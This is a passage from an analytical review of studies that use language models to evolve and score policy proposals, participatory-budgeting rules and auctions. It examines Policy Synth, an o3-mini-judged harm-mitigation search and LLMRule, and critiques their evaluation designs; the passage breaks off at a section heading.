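Users write the problem statement and can change the instructions for searching and ranking, for example to favour proposals that a particular government has the legal power to adopt. They can also edit the program's output at each stage and switch off problems outside their mandate, so the program doesn't look for solutions to them.

People can also vote. All Our Ideas, a website run by the Citizens Foundation, asks visitors to choose between two options at a time, and Policy Synth can use such votes to rank problems or solutions. According to the copy of the project's description at StandardLaw, people and AI both rank fitness, and the human ranking gets more weight. That would tie the score more closely to what people want. However, the paper reports no run in which people's votes decided which proposals survived each generation, and the tests in its appendix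 had no human intervention after the problem statement.

### The election study

In 2023, GovLab used Smarter Crowdsourcing to look for ways to counter attempts to undermine American elections. The client was Democracy Fund, a philanthropy, according to the Citizens Foundation's *Smarter Crowdsourcing* (2024). Experts produced 14 recommendations against misuse of the legal system, such as baseless lawsuits and floods of freedom-of-information requests, and 13 against election-related violence. The researchers gave Policy Synth the same two problems and let it evolve solutions for 15 generations.

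For each problem, GPT-4 then compared 65 of the evolved solutions with every expert recommendation. It estimated what percentage of the recommendation's core idea each solution contained, with 100% counting as a full match. The last two rows of this table come from recounting the paper's detailed results using a stricter standard.

| | Misuse of the legal system | Election-related violence |
|---|---|---|
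| Expert recommendations | 14 | 13 |
| Pairs that GPT-4 rated | 910 | 845 |
| Pairs with a full match | 132 | 64 |
| Recommendations with at least one full match | 8 | 10 |
| Recommendations with at least two | 7 | 8 |
| Recommendations with at least five | 6 | 6 |

Bjarnason and colleagues write that Policy Synth produced 132 and 64 solutions that fully matched at least one recommendation. The first figure can't be a number of solutions, since GPT-4 compared only 65. Both figures add up the full matches for each recommendation, so a solution that matched three recommendations counts three times.

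The average solution to the legal problem fully matched two recommendations. This may reflect the solutions' breadth more than their insight, because the researchers had told GPT-4 that it was fine for a solution to do more than a recommendation required. A proposal with ten loosely connected measures could match ten recommendations without being marked down for its lack of focus.

The matches were also concentrated, with four of the 14 legal recommendations accounting for 112 of the 132 pairs. Of the 65 solutions, 45 matched a recommendation to protect election offices through legal advocacy and similar support, and 26 matched one to help groups that track or fight malicious lawsuits. Another 23 matched a call to involve stakeholders in finding solutions, and 18 matched a call to engage communities and build coalitions, both of which would fit almost any proposal that mentions partners.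 The voting prompt may have contributed, because its reminder about philanthropies, community groups and legal advocacy groups seems to have been written for the election project. If the judge received that reminder during those runs, selection would have favoured proposals that mention legal advocacy and partnerships.

The evolved solutions matched more specific recommendations less well. Four of the legal recommendations concerned freedom-of-information requests, and the solutions fully matched only one of them. None of the 65 solutions contained more than half of a recommendation to study the side effects of changing freedom-of-information law. For election violence, no solution fully matched either the recommendation to collect data on threats and attitudes over many years or the one to change the law, for instance to protect officials' personal information.

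Some of GPT-4's 100% match ratings look generous. The experts recommended that bodies with disciplinary authority act swiftly against lawyers and firms that bring malicious lawsuits. One evolved solution would have philanthropies lobby for new laws that penalise misuse of the courts and let judges dismiss baseless cases quickly. This was one of only two solutions that GPT-4 rated a 100% match for the recommendation, although enforcing existing professional rules and passing new laws are different measures, carried out by different people.

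Each recommendation had 65 chances to be matched, so even a small error rate could produce many false matches. If GPT-4 wrongly declared a full match in one pair out of a hundred, independently each time, each recommendation would have a 48% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99^65). Even if no solution really matched any of the 14 legal recommendations, nearly seven would then count as matched on average. Nobody measured the actual error rate. Random errors can't explain 45 matches for one recommendation, but they could explain the three recommendations, across both problems, that had exactly one match.

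Even a perfect rater would have measured similarity to the experts' recommendations rather than quality. Those recommendations were untested, and one was simply to fund more research and consult more experts. Bjarnason and colleagues also present as successes some ideas the experts had not suggested, including a legal defence fund for officials, mental health support for election workers, and location data in mobile alerts about threats. These may well be good ideas, but hardly any result could count against the toolkit if both matching the experts and differing from them are treated as successes.

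The study also doesn't measure what evolution contributed. The initial solutions came from web pages about the same problems, which probably already contained ideas like the experts', so the matches could come entirely from the web search. The researchers could have tested this by having GPT-4 rate the initial population in the same way, or by comparing the evolved solutions with the best of an equally expensive batch of unevolved ones, but the paper contains neither comparison. Its appendix illustrates how individual solutions changed over the generations but doesn't measure whether they got better.

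Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call the study a pilot, not a robust scientific experiment, and say they used a model as rater because they lacked time and capacity. They also acknowledge that models have trouble with logic and meaning in context, that counting similar statements is an incomplete measure, and that the toolkit may reproduce biases in its sources or add its own. For a future experiment, they planned to have people rate the solutions alongside models, to check how well the two agreed, and to score the proposals on their own merits. They still conclude that Policy Synth "can be an effective tool" for finding existing solutions and generating new ones. The study gives some support to the claim about finding existing solutions, at least for broad and familiar ideas. The GovLab's *Policy Synth*, a page about the project, presents the study as showing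 that AI makes participatory problem-solving more effective by turning ideas into proposals faster, but the comparison measured neither speed nor effectiveness.

### Use since 2024

The best-documented later use is in New Jersey, where a state task force wanted to know how generative AI would affect workers. A model wrote 96 statements describing possible problems, and more than 2,200 private-sector workers ranked them through paired votes on All Our Ideas in the summer of 2024. The Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025) reports that Policy Synth generated 1,451 proposals from its own research and another 1,101 on the workers' main concerns. According to the Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024), the program evolved solutions over multiple generations and gave each an Elo rating, then experts and workshop participants reviewed and voted on every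 output.

Experts cut the roughly 2,550 proposals to a shortlist of 40. The process produced four recommendations: expand training in AI skills, improve the state's career website with AI-based monitoring of the labour market, give workers more support in changing jobs, and help small businesses adopt AI. All four are sensible, but a committee could have thought of any of them without generating thousands of proposals. The search may have supplied evidence and details, but the recommendations alone don't show what it added.

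The state began training its employees and building the monitoring system. The Citizens Foundation counts these as results of the process, but it is unclear how much Policy Synth contributed to them. The task force also surveyed residents, businesses and institutions, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. By December 2024, a month after the task force published its report, 10,000 public employees had already trained or practised with AI tools, so at least part of the training programme had probably started before the report.

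Other users have included a national literacy project with the Museum of Science in Boston, which is listed in the Burnes Center's *Policy Synth*. Boston schools have also used the toolkit, which evolved ways to narrow the reading gap. Some projects the Citizens Foundation now advertises use other parts of the software and don't appear to evolve anything. One checks Icelandic law for unjustified additions to European Union directives, and another rewrites state job descriptions to remove unnecessary degree requirements.

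The 2026 version of the toolkit still breeds proposals over many generations and ranks them by Elo. Users can now run the same analysis with GPT, Claude and Gemini and compare the results, which would help reveal a bias that only one model has. The election study used models that are now several generations old. Current ones would probably write better proposals and judge them more reliably, but they wouldn't fix the flaws in the study's design.

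The human evaluation that Bjarnason and colleagues planned does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. Data from the New Jersey project could provide part of it with little extra work. The program gave its solutions Elo ratings before anyone reviewed them, and experts then chose 40 proposals. If most of the 40 ranked near the top, the model's votes agreed with expert judgement on a real policy question, but if they were scattered across the ranking, the votes were a poor guide for selection. The Citizens Foundation does not give the 40 proposals' ranks in its accounts of the project.

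## A genetic algorithm that selects measures against AI harms

Barnett and colleagues give their genetic algorithm much less freedom than Policy Synth, where a model writes new proposals freely and votes on them. Their algorithm only chooses which measures to combine from a fixed list written by members of the public. The study covers three harms that generative AI could cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The fitness score is a published formula, so readers can check why one set of measures scores higher than another.

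### Where the stories and measures come from

The search needs short stories about each harm. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write such stories, each about 300 words long and set in the United States in 2029. In one story about manipulation, a day labourer's news feed shows him an article claiming that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight, while an unseen adversary floods his town's media with false content. GPT-4 couldn't produce enough usable stories for 11 of the 50 harms they tested, including discrimination, so a search built on this method can't yet cover every harm.

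For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) showed people these stories and asked who could prevent the harm and what they should do. Each person made 12 suggestions. The researchers merged similar ones and dropped those that weren't policies, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI content. A second group rated the rest. Further merging left the 2026 study with 31 measures against manipulation, 16 against unemployment and 26 against sensationalism. Most are a single sentence, such as "News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories."

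### The fitness formula

The fitness score of a set of measures is

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the perceived reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1, and the user chooses them before the search starts.

To find M, the program has o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite three stories about the harm as if the chosen measures were law. With a different prompt, o3-mini then judges both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, which is the number of people the harm could affect. M is the average over the three stories of

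0.65 × (severity before − severity after) + 0.35 × (magnitude before − magnitude after)

For example, if severity falls from 4.2 to 2.7 and magnitude from 4.0 to 3.0, the story contributes 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 1.0, or about 1.3.

C is the sum of the costs of the chosen measures. The four authors, whose expertise includes law, policy, journalism and AI, served as the expert panel and rated each measure's cost. A 1 means that existing budgets can absorb the cost, a 2 that the measure needs some new funding, and a 3 that it needs substantial funding or a major change in operations. A 4 means that the measure is not viable for legal or technical reasons. A single 4 overrides the other ratings, and the program rejects any set containing that measure if the formula includes cost.

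The cost rating covers only the burden on whoever the measure names. Having news publishers fact-check all their stories is rated 3, but a government order that technology companies and publishers check facts is rated only 1, although publishers would have to do much of the same work. A search could therefore get a better score by choosing the order instead of the action.

D is the average of the public's ratings of the chosen measures (agreement times priority, at most 21). The formula uses an average because a sum would reward choosing every measure. But adding a measure rated below the current average lowers D, so D is highest when the set contains only the most popular measure.

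M, C and D have different units, so the program normalises them. It generates 1,000 random sets for each harm and records the mean and standard deviation of the severity drop, magnitude drop, cost and public support. It then expresses each value as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean.

The formula favours small sets. Of the two most popular measures against manipulation, transparency by technology companies about data collection has a cost of 2 and a support rating of 19.74, and transparency by news publishers about AI use has a cost of 1 and a rating of 18.90. Adopting both instead of only the first raises the cost from 2 to 3 and lowers average support to 19.32. The formula therefore counts the pair as less popular than the first measure alone, although people may want both. If the standard deviations are 4 for cost and 1 for support, which is roughly what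 the published ratings imply for random sets averaging seven measures, the second measure loses 0.25 on cost and 0.42 on support. With equal weights, it must then raise M by at least 0.67 standard deviations to be worth adding. A government campaign to raise awareness of AI harms, with a cost of 1 and a rating of 16.24, would have to raise M by 2 standard deviations if added instead.

In their account of the normalised scores, Barnett and colleagues report that F averages 0.63 and explain this by noting that the formula adds two components and subtracts one. That explanation fails if each component averages zero, because any weighted combination of them would also average zero. The figure may come from candidates that the search had already improved. A constant offset wouldn't change which set wins, but roulette-wheel selection requires positive scores. With a mean of 0.63 and a standard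 deviation of 1.01, about a quarter of the scores would be negative if they followed a bell curve, and the paper doesn't explain how the program handles negative scores.

### Running the search

The population size depends on the number of feasible measures and the average number of measures in a random set. For manipulation, with 22 feasible measures and an average of seven in a set, the calculation is (22 × 2^7 / 7) / 2, or 201. The populations for unemployment and sensationalism are 105 and 136. The runs for all three harms use a crossover rate of 0.80, a mutation rate of 0.03 and three elites.

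Scoring one set takes three rewrites and three judgements of the results, so an initial population of 201 needs about 1,200 calls to the model. A run for one harm and one choice of weights cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

Excluding the nonviable measures shrinks the number of possible sets of measures against manipulation from two billion to about four million, still far too many to score one by one. With equal weights, however, the winning sets contained only one or two measures. There are just 253 such sets among 22 measures, so scoring them all would cost little more than scoring the initial population. A genetic algorithm is more useful when the best sets are larger. Even then, a greedy search, which adds the most helpful measure at each step, might do as well for less money. Barnett and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

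### How closely the judge matches people

The judge, o3-mini, is prompted to play a panel of five people, including a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen and a professor of communication. It gives all five sets of scores in a single response, and the program uses the combination that best matches human ratings.

Barnett and colleagues developed the prompt using ratings of 234 stories about 39 harms from the 2024 study. Six or seven people had rated each story, and they rarely agreed, with an average reliability between raters of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers therefore collected more ratings for 18 test stories, six for each of the three harms in the search. They recruited 109 American residents to rate six stories each, which gave about 36 ratings per story. The judge's scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for magnitude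 and 0.616 for plausibility. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups, and the judge did not match any group significantly better than another.

These correlations are imprecise because there were only 18 stories. The standard 95% confidence intervals are about 0.52 to 0.92 for severity, 0.36 to 0.88 for magnitude and 0.21 to 0.84 for plausibility. The researchers also tried eight OpenAI models with various settings, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they used results on the test stories to choose among them. If they did, the correlations are probably somewhat too high.

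The judge did better on the test stories than on the stories used to develop its prompt, when one would normally expect the reverse. Barnett and colleagues suspected that the older ratings were too noisy and ran two stress tests. The judge's errors were larger on stories that people disagreed about, and its performance fell when the researchers drew smaller random samples from the test data. Both results fit their explanation, and so does a simple calculation. If 0.07 is the correlation between two individual raters, the average of n raters has a reliability of

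0.07n / (1 + 0.07(n − 1))

and no judge can be expected to correlate with that average more strongly than the square root of this number. The ceiling is about 0.56 with six raters and 0.85 with 36. If people disagreed as much about the test stories, a correlation of 0.794 on severity is close to the best possible.

However, the formula uses the drop between two scores, and the researchers validated only the individual scores. A judge that recognised the story but ignored the measures might give every version of the pesticide story a 4.5 and every version of a milder one a 3. Its scores could still correlate well with people's, because some stories are worse than others, but every drop would be zero. A better test would correlate the judge's drops with people's drops. The 2024 data has 117 pairs of original and rewritten stories for this, although the result would be noisy with so few raters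 per pair.

The validation also used more ordinary stories than the search selects. In the 2024 pairs, GPT-4 rewrote every story under the same policy, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. During the search, o3-mini rewrites stories under sets of up to 15 measures, and the program keeps the sets with the largest drops. The judge could therefore match people well on the 18 test stories and still be badly wrong about the sets the program keeps.

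The 2024 ratings give a rough idea of what people consider a large effect. Under Article 50, raters scored the manipulation stories 0.67 points less severe and the unemployment stories 0.56 less severe, but the sensationalism stories 0.25 more severe. Only the change for manipulation was statistically significant. Among all 39 harms, the largest average drop was 1.1. In the 2026 search, the winning sets lowered the judge's severity score by an average of 1.19 to 1.76, depending on the weights. With equal weights, the average drop was 1.28, usually from a single measure.

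These figures suggest that the judge may rate the effects as larger than people would, though they aren't directly comparable, because the policies and the rewriting models differ and the search had picked the best of many sets. The sensationalism results add to this suspicion. More than half of the winning sets for that harm require news publishers to disclose their use of AI, which is close to the policy under which people rated the stories slightly worse. There were too few ratings to show that disclosure backfires. The researchers could settle the question by asking people to rate stories rewritten under the winning sets. They paid the 109 participants $3 each, so a second group of that size would cost about $330, as much as a few runs.

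### What the rewritten stories assume

The model that rewrites a story also determines how well the measures work. Its prompt presents them as already enacted in law, and no later step evaluates whether companies would comply or how a government would enforce the law. This favours measures that simply prescribe the desired result, because much of the harm is gone by definition once a story treats them as facts. Half of the winning sets for unemployment include "News publishers should not replace journalists with AI." In 63% of the winning sets for sensationalism, publishers must check all content and reject sensationalised stories.

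A rewrite can also soften the harm without removing it. In one original story, a journalist called Jenna has lost her job to AI and still feels hurt by it. In the rewritten version, publishers have strengthened the human element in journalism and limited AI in news stories. Jenna now enjoys a newspaper full of warm, human writing, but she is still out of work because "the shifting demands of the industry had drawn her away from her old desk." Barnett and colleagues don't give the judge's scores for this example.

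The judge's instructions make this problem worse because they require it to choose the least severe plausible interpretation when details are sparse or ambiguous. A rewrite that mentions eight new measures has less room to describe the harm, so it may score lower just because it is vaguer. The pesticide story shows how this could happen. In o3-mini's rewrite under eight measures, the labourer no longer considers drinking pesticide, and the adversary who was flooding the town's media has disappeared without explanation. A placebo test could measure this effect by adding irrelevant measures, such as new parking rules, and checking whether the severity score still falls.

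The plausibility check is unlikely to catch such cases. The program rejects a set if a story scores below 3 for plausibility, which happened less than 0.1% of the time. Under the prompt, the judge must give exactly 3, a passing score, when it can't determine plausibility. The criterion also concerns whether the described harm could occur by 2029, so a story in which a law works implausibly well can pass.

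M measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction, so even a judge that matched people perfectly would only predict how bad readers find a story. Barnett and colleagues intend the method to show policymakers which options deserve a proper evaluation, perhaps a randomised trial. This is a reasonable use for a cheap method if perceived and actual reductions are at least roughly correlated, which the study doesn't test.

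### Whether a bias towards its own writing would matter

GPT-4 wrote the original stories, while o3-mini both wrote and judged the rewritten ones. If o3-mini favours its own writing, it might score the rewritten stories as less severe than they are. Barnett and colleagues reply that this would inflate the drops in severity but not affect the search, because the scores are relative.

This is right only if the inflation affects all sets in the same way, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The normalisation also removes proportional inflation, such as every drop being 20% too large. But if the inflation differs between sets, the judge may rank a worse set above a better one.

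For example, suppose a set of three measures actually lowers severity by 1.2 points and a set of ten others lowers it by 1.1. If the judge adds 0.1 for every measure, the sets score 1.5 and 2.1, so the larger set gets the higher score although it is slightly less effective. This kind of error is quite possible, because a rewrite that must include ten measures probably keeps less of GPT-4's text than one that must include three.

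The researchers also had two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, score original and rewritten stories. Claude's scores were consistently lower than o3-mini's, but the drops from original to rewritten stories did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against a large bias specific to o3-mini. It doesn't show that the models would rank the sets in the same order, since two models can have the same average drop but give the largest drop to different sets. The paper also doesn't report how many stories were compared, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference. And comparing models won't reveal the problem if they all score a rewrite as less severe because it is vague. A more direct check would be to have Claude rescore the final population of each run and see whether the same set wins.

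### Results with different weights

Barnett and colleagues ran the search twice for each harm with each of the following weightings, so every row averages six runs.

| Emphasis | Harm (α) | Cost (β) | Support (γ) | Measures chosen, average (range) | Severity drop | Magnitude drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 (1–2) | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 (7–15) | 1.76 | 1.60 |
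| Mostly harm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 (3–8) | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Harm and cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 (2–4) | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Harm and support | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 (3–13) | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Mostly support | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 (1–2) | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 (1–2) | 1.42 | 1.24 |

When the algorithm selected measures for their effect on harm alone, it chose about 11, which lowered severity by 1.76. When it also considered cost, but not public support, it chose about three, which lowered severity by 1.67. If the scores can be trusted, the other eight measures add very little. The measures may overlap, since labels on AI-written stories matter less once publishers check every fact. The judge may also lower its score as soon as a story mentions any serious regulation and hardly respond to more. A placebo test would help check this too.

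Small differences in the table may be noise. The five measures chosen under "mostly harm" lowered severity less than the three chosen under "harm and cost". Perhaps the weight on public support led the search to favour popular but less effective measures, or the three-measure sets did better by chance. The study doesn't report how much a set's score changes when o3-mini rewrites the stories again.

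Two-thirds of the winning sets were unique, and runs with the same weights often ended with different sets. Barnett and colleagues see this variety as a useful starting point for deliberation. They attribute it to genetic algorithms' tendency to stop at a local optimum, a set that beats similar sets but may not be the best overall. Random variation in the rewrites could also produce this variety, because if twenty sets are about equally good, the winner depends on chance. Policymakers would then be comparing policies that the search can't reliably rank. Rescoring the winning sets several times with fresh rewrites would show whether their scores really differ.

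Some measures appeared regularly in the winning sets. Transparency by technology companies about data collection was in 69% of the winning sets for manipulation. It was the most popular measure on that list and had a moderate cost of 2. With equal weights, the search selected only this measure against manipulation, although knowing what data a company collects would do little to stop an adversary from spreading false stories.

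The researchers also ran the search on all three harms together, with 62 different measures. With equal weights, the winning sets contained about eight measures instead of one or two, and most of the eight came from the manipulation list. The normalisation may partly explain this. Random sets drawn from a longer list vary more in total cost, so one extra measure adds fewer standard deviations of cost, and the same weight on cost discourages additions less. The search space is also much larger, so the search may have stopped before it had removed every unhelpful measure.

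### When the formula ignored cost

In 12 of the runs, the weight on cost was zero, so the program could choose measures that the experts had called nonviable. It did so in eight of them: all four runs for sensationalism, three of four for manipulation and one of four for unemployment, where only one measure was nonviable. One winning set for sensationalism had 12 measures, four of them nonviable, including a law against using AI to misrepresent facts.

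This could happen without any mistake by the judge. It was asked to score stories in which the law already existed, not whether a democratic government could pass it, and a world where nobody may use AI to misrepresent facts could well contain less sensationalism. A more accurate judge would therefore have led to the same measures, because the fitness score left out a criterion that people care about. The experts had recorded viability as a cost rating of 4, so setting the weight on cost to zero also removed the only check on viability. Barnett and colleagues allowed this deliberately, to show why expert assessment matters. For practical use, they recommend making viability a hard constraint, separate from cost.

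A hard constraint is reliable only if the ratings behind it are, and some of these look inconsistent. In the manipulation list, a government campaign to raise awareness of AI harms has a cost rating of 1. In the sensationalism list, a national government campaign to raise awareness of the harms of AI-generated news is rated nonviable. The panel also rated a government requirement to label any use of AI in journalism as nonviable. Yet Article 50 already requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. American protections for free speech may explain the stricter rating, since the stories take place in the United States.

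The experts' agreement on costs was moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and any one expert could veto a measure. If each of four experts independently vetoes one in 20 viable measures by mistake, the panel will exclude about 19% of them. The panel would exclude fewer viable measures if it had to discuss every disputed veto.

### Fixed weights or a set of trade-offs

Users of this method must set weights for harm reduction, cost and public support before they see any results. The main alternative is a multi-objective algorithm such as NSGA-II, which needs no weights. It looks for the Pareto frontier, the sets of measures that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. Users then compare these sets and choose one.

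Barnett and colleagues prefer fixed weights because they force users to state their priorities openly, instead of picking a favourite policy and justifying it afterwards. This is an advantage in government, but the weights are hard to interpret because they apply to standard deviations among random sets. A minister who says that harm and cost matter equally probably doesn't mean that one standard deviation of each should count the same, and may not realise that adding measures to the list can change the result.

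The researchers acknowledge that a weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose policy A scores 10 for harm reduction and 0 for affordability, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. No weighting will select C, because if the weights sum to 1, C always gets 4 points and either A or B gets at least 5. Yet C is on the Pareto frontier, and many people would choose it over either extreme.

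NSGA-II would show users all three policies. It would also show directly how little eight extra measures add by the judge's estimate, a comparison that took two separate weightings here. But it would not correct the judge's errors, so at each level of cost it would still favour the sets of measures whose effects the judge most overrates.

### Expert and public input in stages

Barnett and colleagues suggest that policymakers might involve people at different stages instead of combining everything in one score. Experts would first remove measures that aren't viable. The algorithm would then optimize for harm reduction alone, an expert panel would estimate the cost of the resulting measures, and the public would vote on which to adopt.

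This order solves the problem of nonviable measures and lets people weigh costs and preferences on actual packages. But in the middle stage, the AI judge's score alone decides which options survive, so that stage is the most exposed to the judge's errors. That stage also tends to produce large sets. In the experiment, runs scored only on harm produced sets of 7 to 15 measures, and a three-measure set with nearly the same effect would never have reached the experts or the public. Policymakers could avoid this by also running the search with some weight on cost and submitting both the small and the large sets for review.

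The researchers also mention exploring different weights from the start. For either approach, they recommend consulting a representative sample of the people affected and a panel of relevant experts, because their study relied on online participants and on the authors' ratings. They have not yet tried the method with policymakers.

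## Budget voting rules evolved against a computed score

Barnett and colleagues publish their fitness formula, but its most important term comes from an AI judge. A search doesn't need an AI judge if a program can run each candidate and measure the result. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on projects, such as playgrounds and road repairs, that compete for public money, and a rule turns the votes into a list of projects to fund. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) evolves such rules with a system called LLMRule.

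Most cities use a greedy rule, which goes through projects from most votes to fewest and funds each one the remaining money can cover. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) says this can let the largest group of voters take the whole budget. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects whose supporters can pay for them together. In Aarau, Switzerland, it selected 17 projects, ten more than the greedy rule would have, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024). But Equal Shares may replace a large, popular project with several small ones. LLMRule searches for rules that are about as fair as Equal Shares but give voters more of what they approved.

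### Rules written as code

Each candidate is a one-sentence description and a short Python function that gives every project a priority based on its cost, the budget and the votes. Fixed code then funds projects in order of priority, skipping any that no longer fit the budget, so no candidate can overspend.

GPT-4o mini writes 20 initial rules, and the search runs for 20 generations. A rule's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(rank + 20), so the best rule is only about twice as likely to be chosen as the worst. For crossover, the model is given two rules and told to write one with a "totally different form", which means departing from the parents more than combining them. For mutation, it is given one rule and its fitness score. It is told to change the rule's parameters if the score is positive, or to make the rule more proportional if the score is negative, so that a large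 enough group that agrees on some projects gets them funded. The best 20 of the parents and offspring survive. When the top three rules stay the same for three generations, the model also writes new versions of these instructions.

### The fitness formula

The formula combines utility and fairness. In the main experiment, a voter's satisfaction is the amount spent on projects they approved. Utility, U, is the total satisfaction of all voters divided by the highest total possible within the budget.

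To measure fairness, the program looks for groups of voters who approve the same projects and whose share of the budget would pay for them. In each group, it finds the member who does worst. It divides that person's satisfaction with the funded list by the satisfaction the group's own projects would have given, and counts anything above 1 as 1. Fairness, φ, is the average over all groups. The fitness score is then the average over past votes of

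U − penalty, where the penalty is 1 if φ < ε and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε is the highest average fairness that any existing rule achieved on the votes used in the search.

Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend. Sixty approve a sports hall, and 55 of them also approve park repairs. The other 40 approve a library extension and a playground.

| Project | Cost | Approval | Priority under an evolved rule |
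|---|---|---|---|
| Sports hall | $90,000 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Park repairs | $55,000 | 55% | 0.48 |
| Library extension | $20,000 | 40% | 0.53 |
| Playground | $15,000 | 40% | 0.55 |

The greedy rule funds the hall, which leaves too little money for any other project. Total satisfaction is 60 × $90,000, or $5.4 million. This is the highest possible total, so U is 1. The 40 other residents get nothing, although their $40,000 share would pay for both their projects. Four sets of projects have supporters who could pay for them: the park, the library, the playground, and the library and playground together. The park's supporters are satisfied because they get the hall, but the other three groups score 0, so φ is 0.25. If ε is 0.95, the greedy rule's fitness is 1 − 1 = 0. Funding the three smaller projects instead gives a total satisfaction of $4.4 million, so U is 0.82, φ is 1 and the fitness is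 0.82.

The last column of the table uses a rule that LLMRule evolved:

priority = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost/budget)

The rule ranks projects by approval but penalizes expensive ones. A project that costs the whole budget needs four times the approval of a free one to rank equally. Here, the rule funds the three smaller projects.

Checking every group of voters would take far too long. Thach and colleagues prove that for each set of projects, the program needs to check only the largest group, because if all its members are satisfied, so are the members of any smaller group within it. The number of project sets still doubles with every added project, so they used only votes with 25 projects or fewer.

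The formula as printed applies the penalty to each vote separately. A rule with a utility of 0.8 that is unfair in 30% of votes therefore scores 0.5. Because this score is positive, the model gets a mutation prompt to adjust the parameters, not to make the rule fairer.

### Results on other votes

The researchers used 617 past votes from Pabulib, a public library that Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Participatory Budgeting*. For ballots on which voters approve projects, the search used 74 American votes with fewer than 1,000 voters each. The tests used 133 other small votes and 225 larger ones. LLMRule's figures are averages over three runs.

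| Rule | Utility, small votes | Fairness, small votes | Utility, large votes | Fairness, large votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible utility | 1.000 | 0.643 | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| Greedy | 0.978 | 0.750 | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| Maximin Support | 0.696 | 0.956 | 0.691 | 0.960 |
| Equal Shares, leftover money spent | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| LLMRule | 0.802 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 0.901 |
| Equal Shares, leftover money spent by LLMRule | 0.775 | 0.951 | 0.774 | 0.943 |

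Maximin Support is another rule designed for proportional results. Equal Shares usually leaves money unspent, so the table shows versions that spend the rest.

LLMRule had higher utility than this version of Equal Shares on both small and large votes. It was fairer on small votes but less fair on large ones. Thach and colleagues call its fairness similar to that of existing proportional rules, but this overstates its fairness on large votes, where it fell short of perfect fairness by 0.099, compared with 0.040 for Maximin Support.

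The paper doesn't show how much evolution contributed. The printed rule ranks projects in the same order as approval share / (1 + cost/budget)². Replacing the exponent 2 with other numbers gives a family of rules, starting with the ordinary greedy rule at 0. Testing a dozen of these would take little time and might do as well as the search, but the paper doesn't compare LLMRule with them or with best-of-n.

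### Auctions that the program repairs before scoring

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) evolve auction rules as code in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*. They want auctions in which bidders can't gain by misstating what an item is worth to them. Their framework repairs candidates that violate this requirement, whereas LLMRule penalises candidates that violate its fairness requirement.

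In one experiment, the model writes only the function that decides who wins the auction. Fixed code then sets the price at the lowest bid above which the winner would always win, and cancels the sale if the winner bid less. This repair ensures that the auction always rewards honest bidding, but it may reduce revenue. Fitness is the repaired auction's average revenue over thousands of simulated sets of bids, so a candidate that needs a drastic repair tends to score badly.

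The clearest gain came in a different problem, where the aim was to return as much of the bidders' payments as possible without encouraging false bids. With two identical items and four bidders, whose values were random numbers between 0 and 1, payments average 0.8 in total. An existing hand-designed rule returned 0.49 of this, and the evolved rule returned 0.58. A neural network returned 0.63, but people can't read it as they can a few lines of code. In the revenue experiment, which used bidders with correlated values, the evolved auction only matched an established design.

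### Why wording earns nothing

When a program computes the score by running the code, a candidate's description has no effect on the score, even if it is wrong. According to the description of one of LLMRule's rules, for ballots on which voters distribute points, the rule ensures that the projects with the highest valuations are funded. The code doesn't ensure this. It uses the number of voters where it should use a number of top projects, so in any ordinary vote it treats every project as a top project, and it only raises their negative priorities to zero. The description also mentions a penalty for cost, but the code subtracts the most from the cheapest projects.

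Thach and colleagues repeat the mistaken claim that the rule prioritises the projects with the highest utility, and an AI judge could easily do the same and give the rule extra points. The claim did not affect the computed score, and the rule did well because of what its code did. The rule's description can still influence the search indirectly, since the model reads it when writing offspring.

### Choosing what counts as fair

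With a computed score, people have to decide what makes a voting rule good when they choose the formula, before the search starts, instead of judging each candidate rule. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) compared the greedy rule with Equal Shares on 35 votes. Equal Shares was fairer, while the greedy rule gave higher total satisfaction, so the paper concluded that the better choice depends on the aims of the vote.

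Thach and colleagues also ran LLMRule with satisfaction measured as the number of funded projects that a voter approved. On large votes, the greedy approach was then fairer (0.967) than LLMRule (0.941) and all of the proportional rules, and its utility was only 0.002 lower than LLMRule's. Counting projects instead of dollars had almost eliminated the conflict between utility and fairness that the search was supposed to resolve.

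The researchers tested each measure separately but didn't report whether a rule evolved for one was fair by the other. They also didn't ask residents which measure matched their idea of fairness. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* describes an experiment that could help, in which participants saw the outcomes of both existing rules and rated how fair they were.

### Overfitting to the votes or bids

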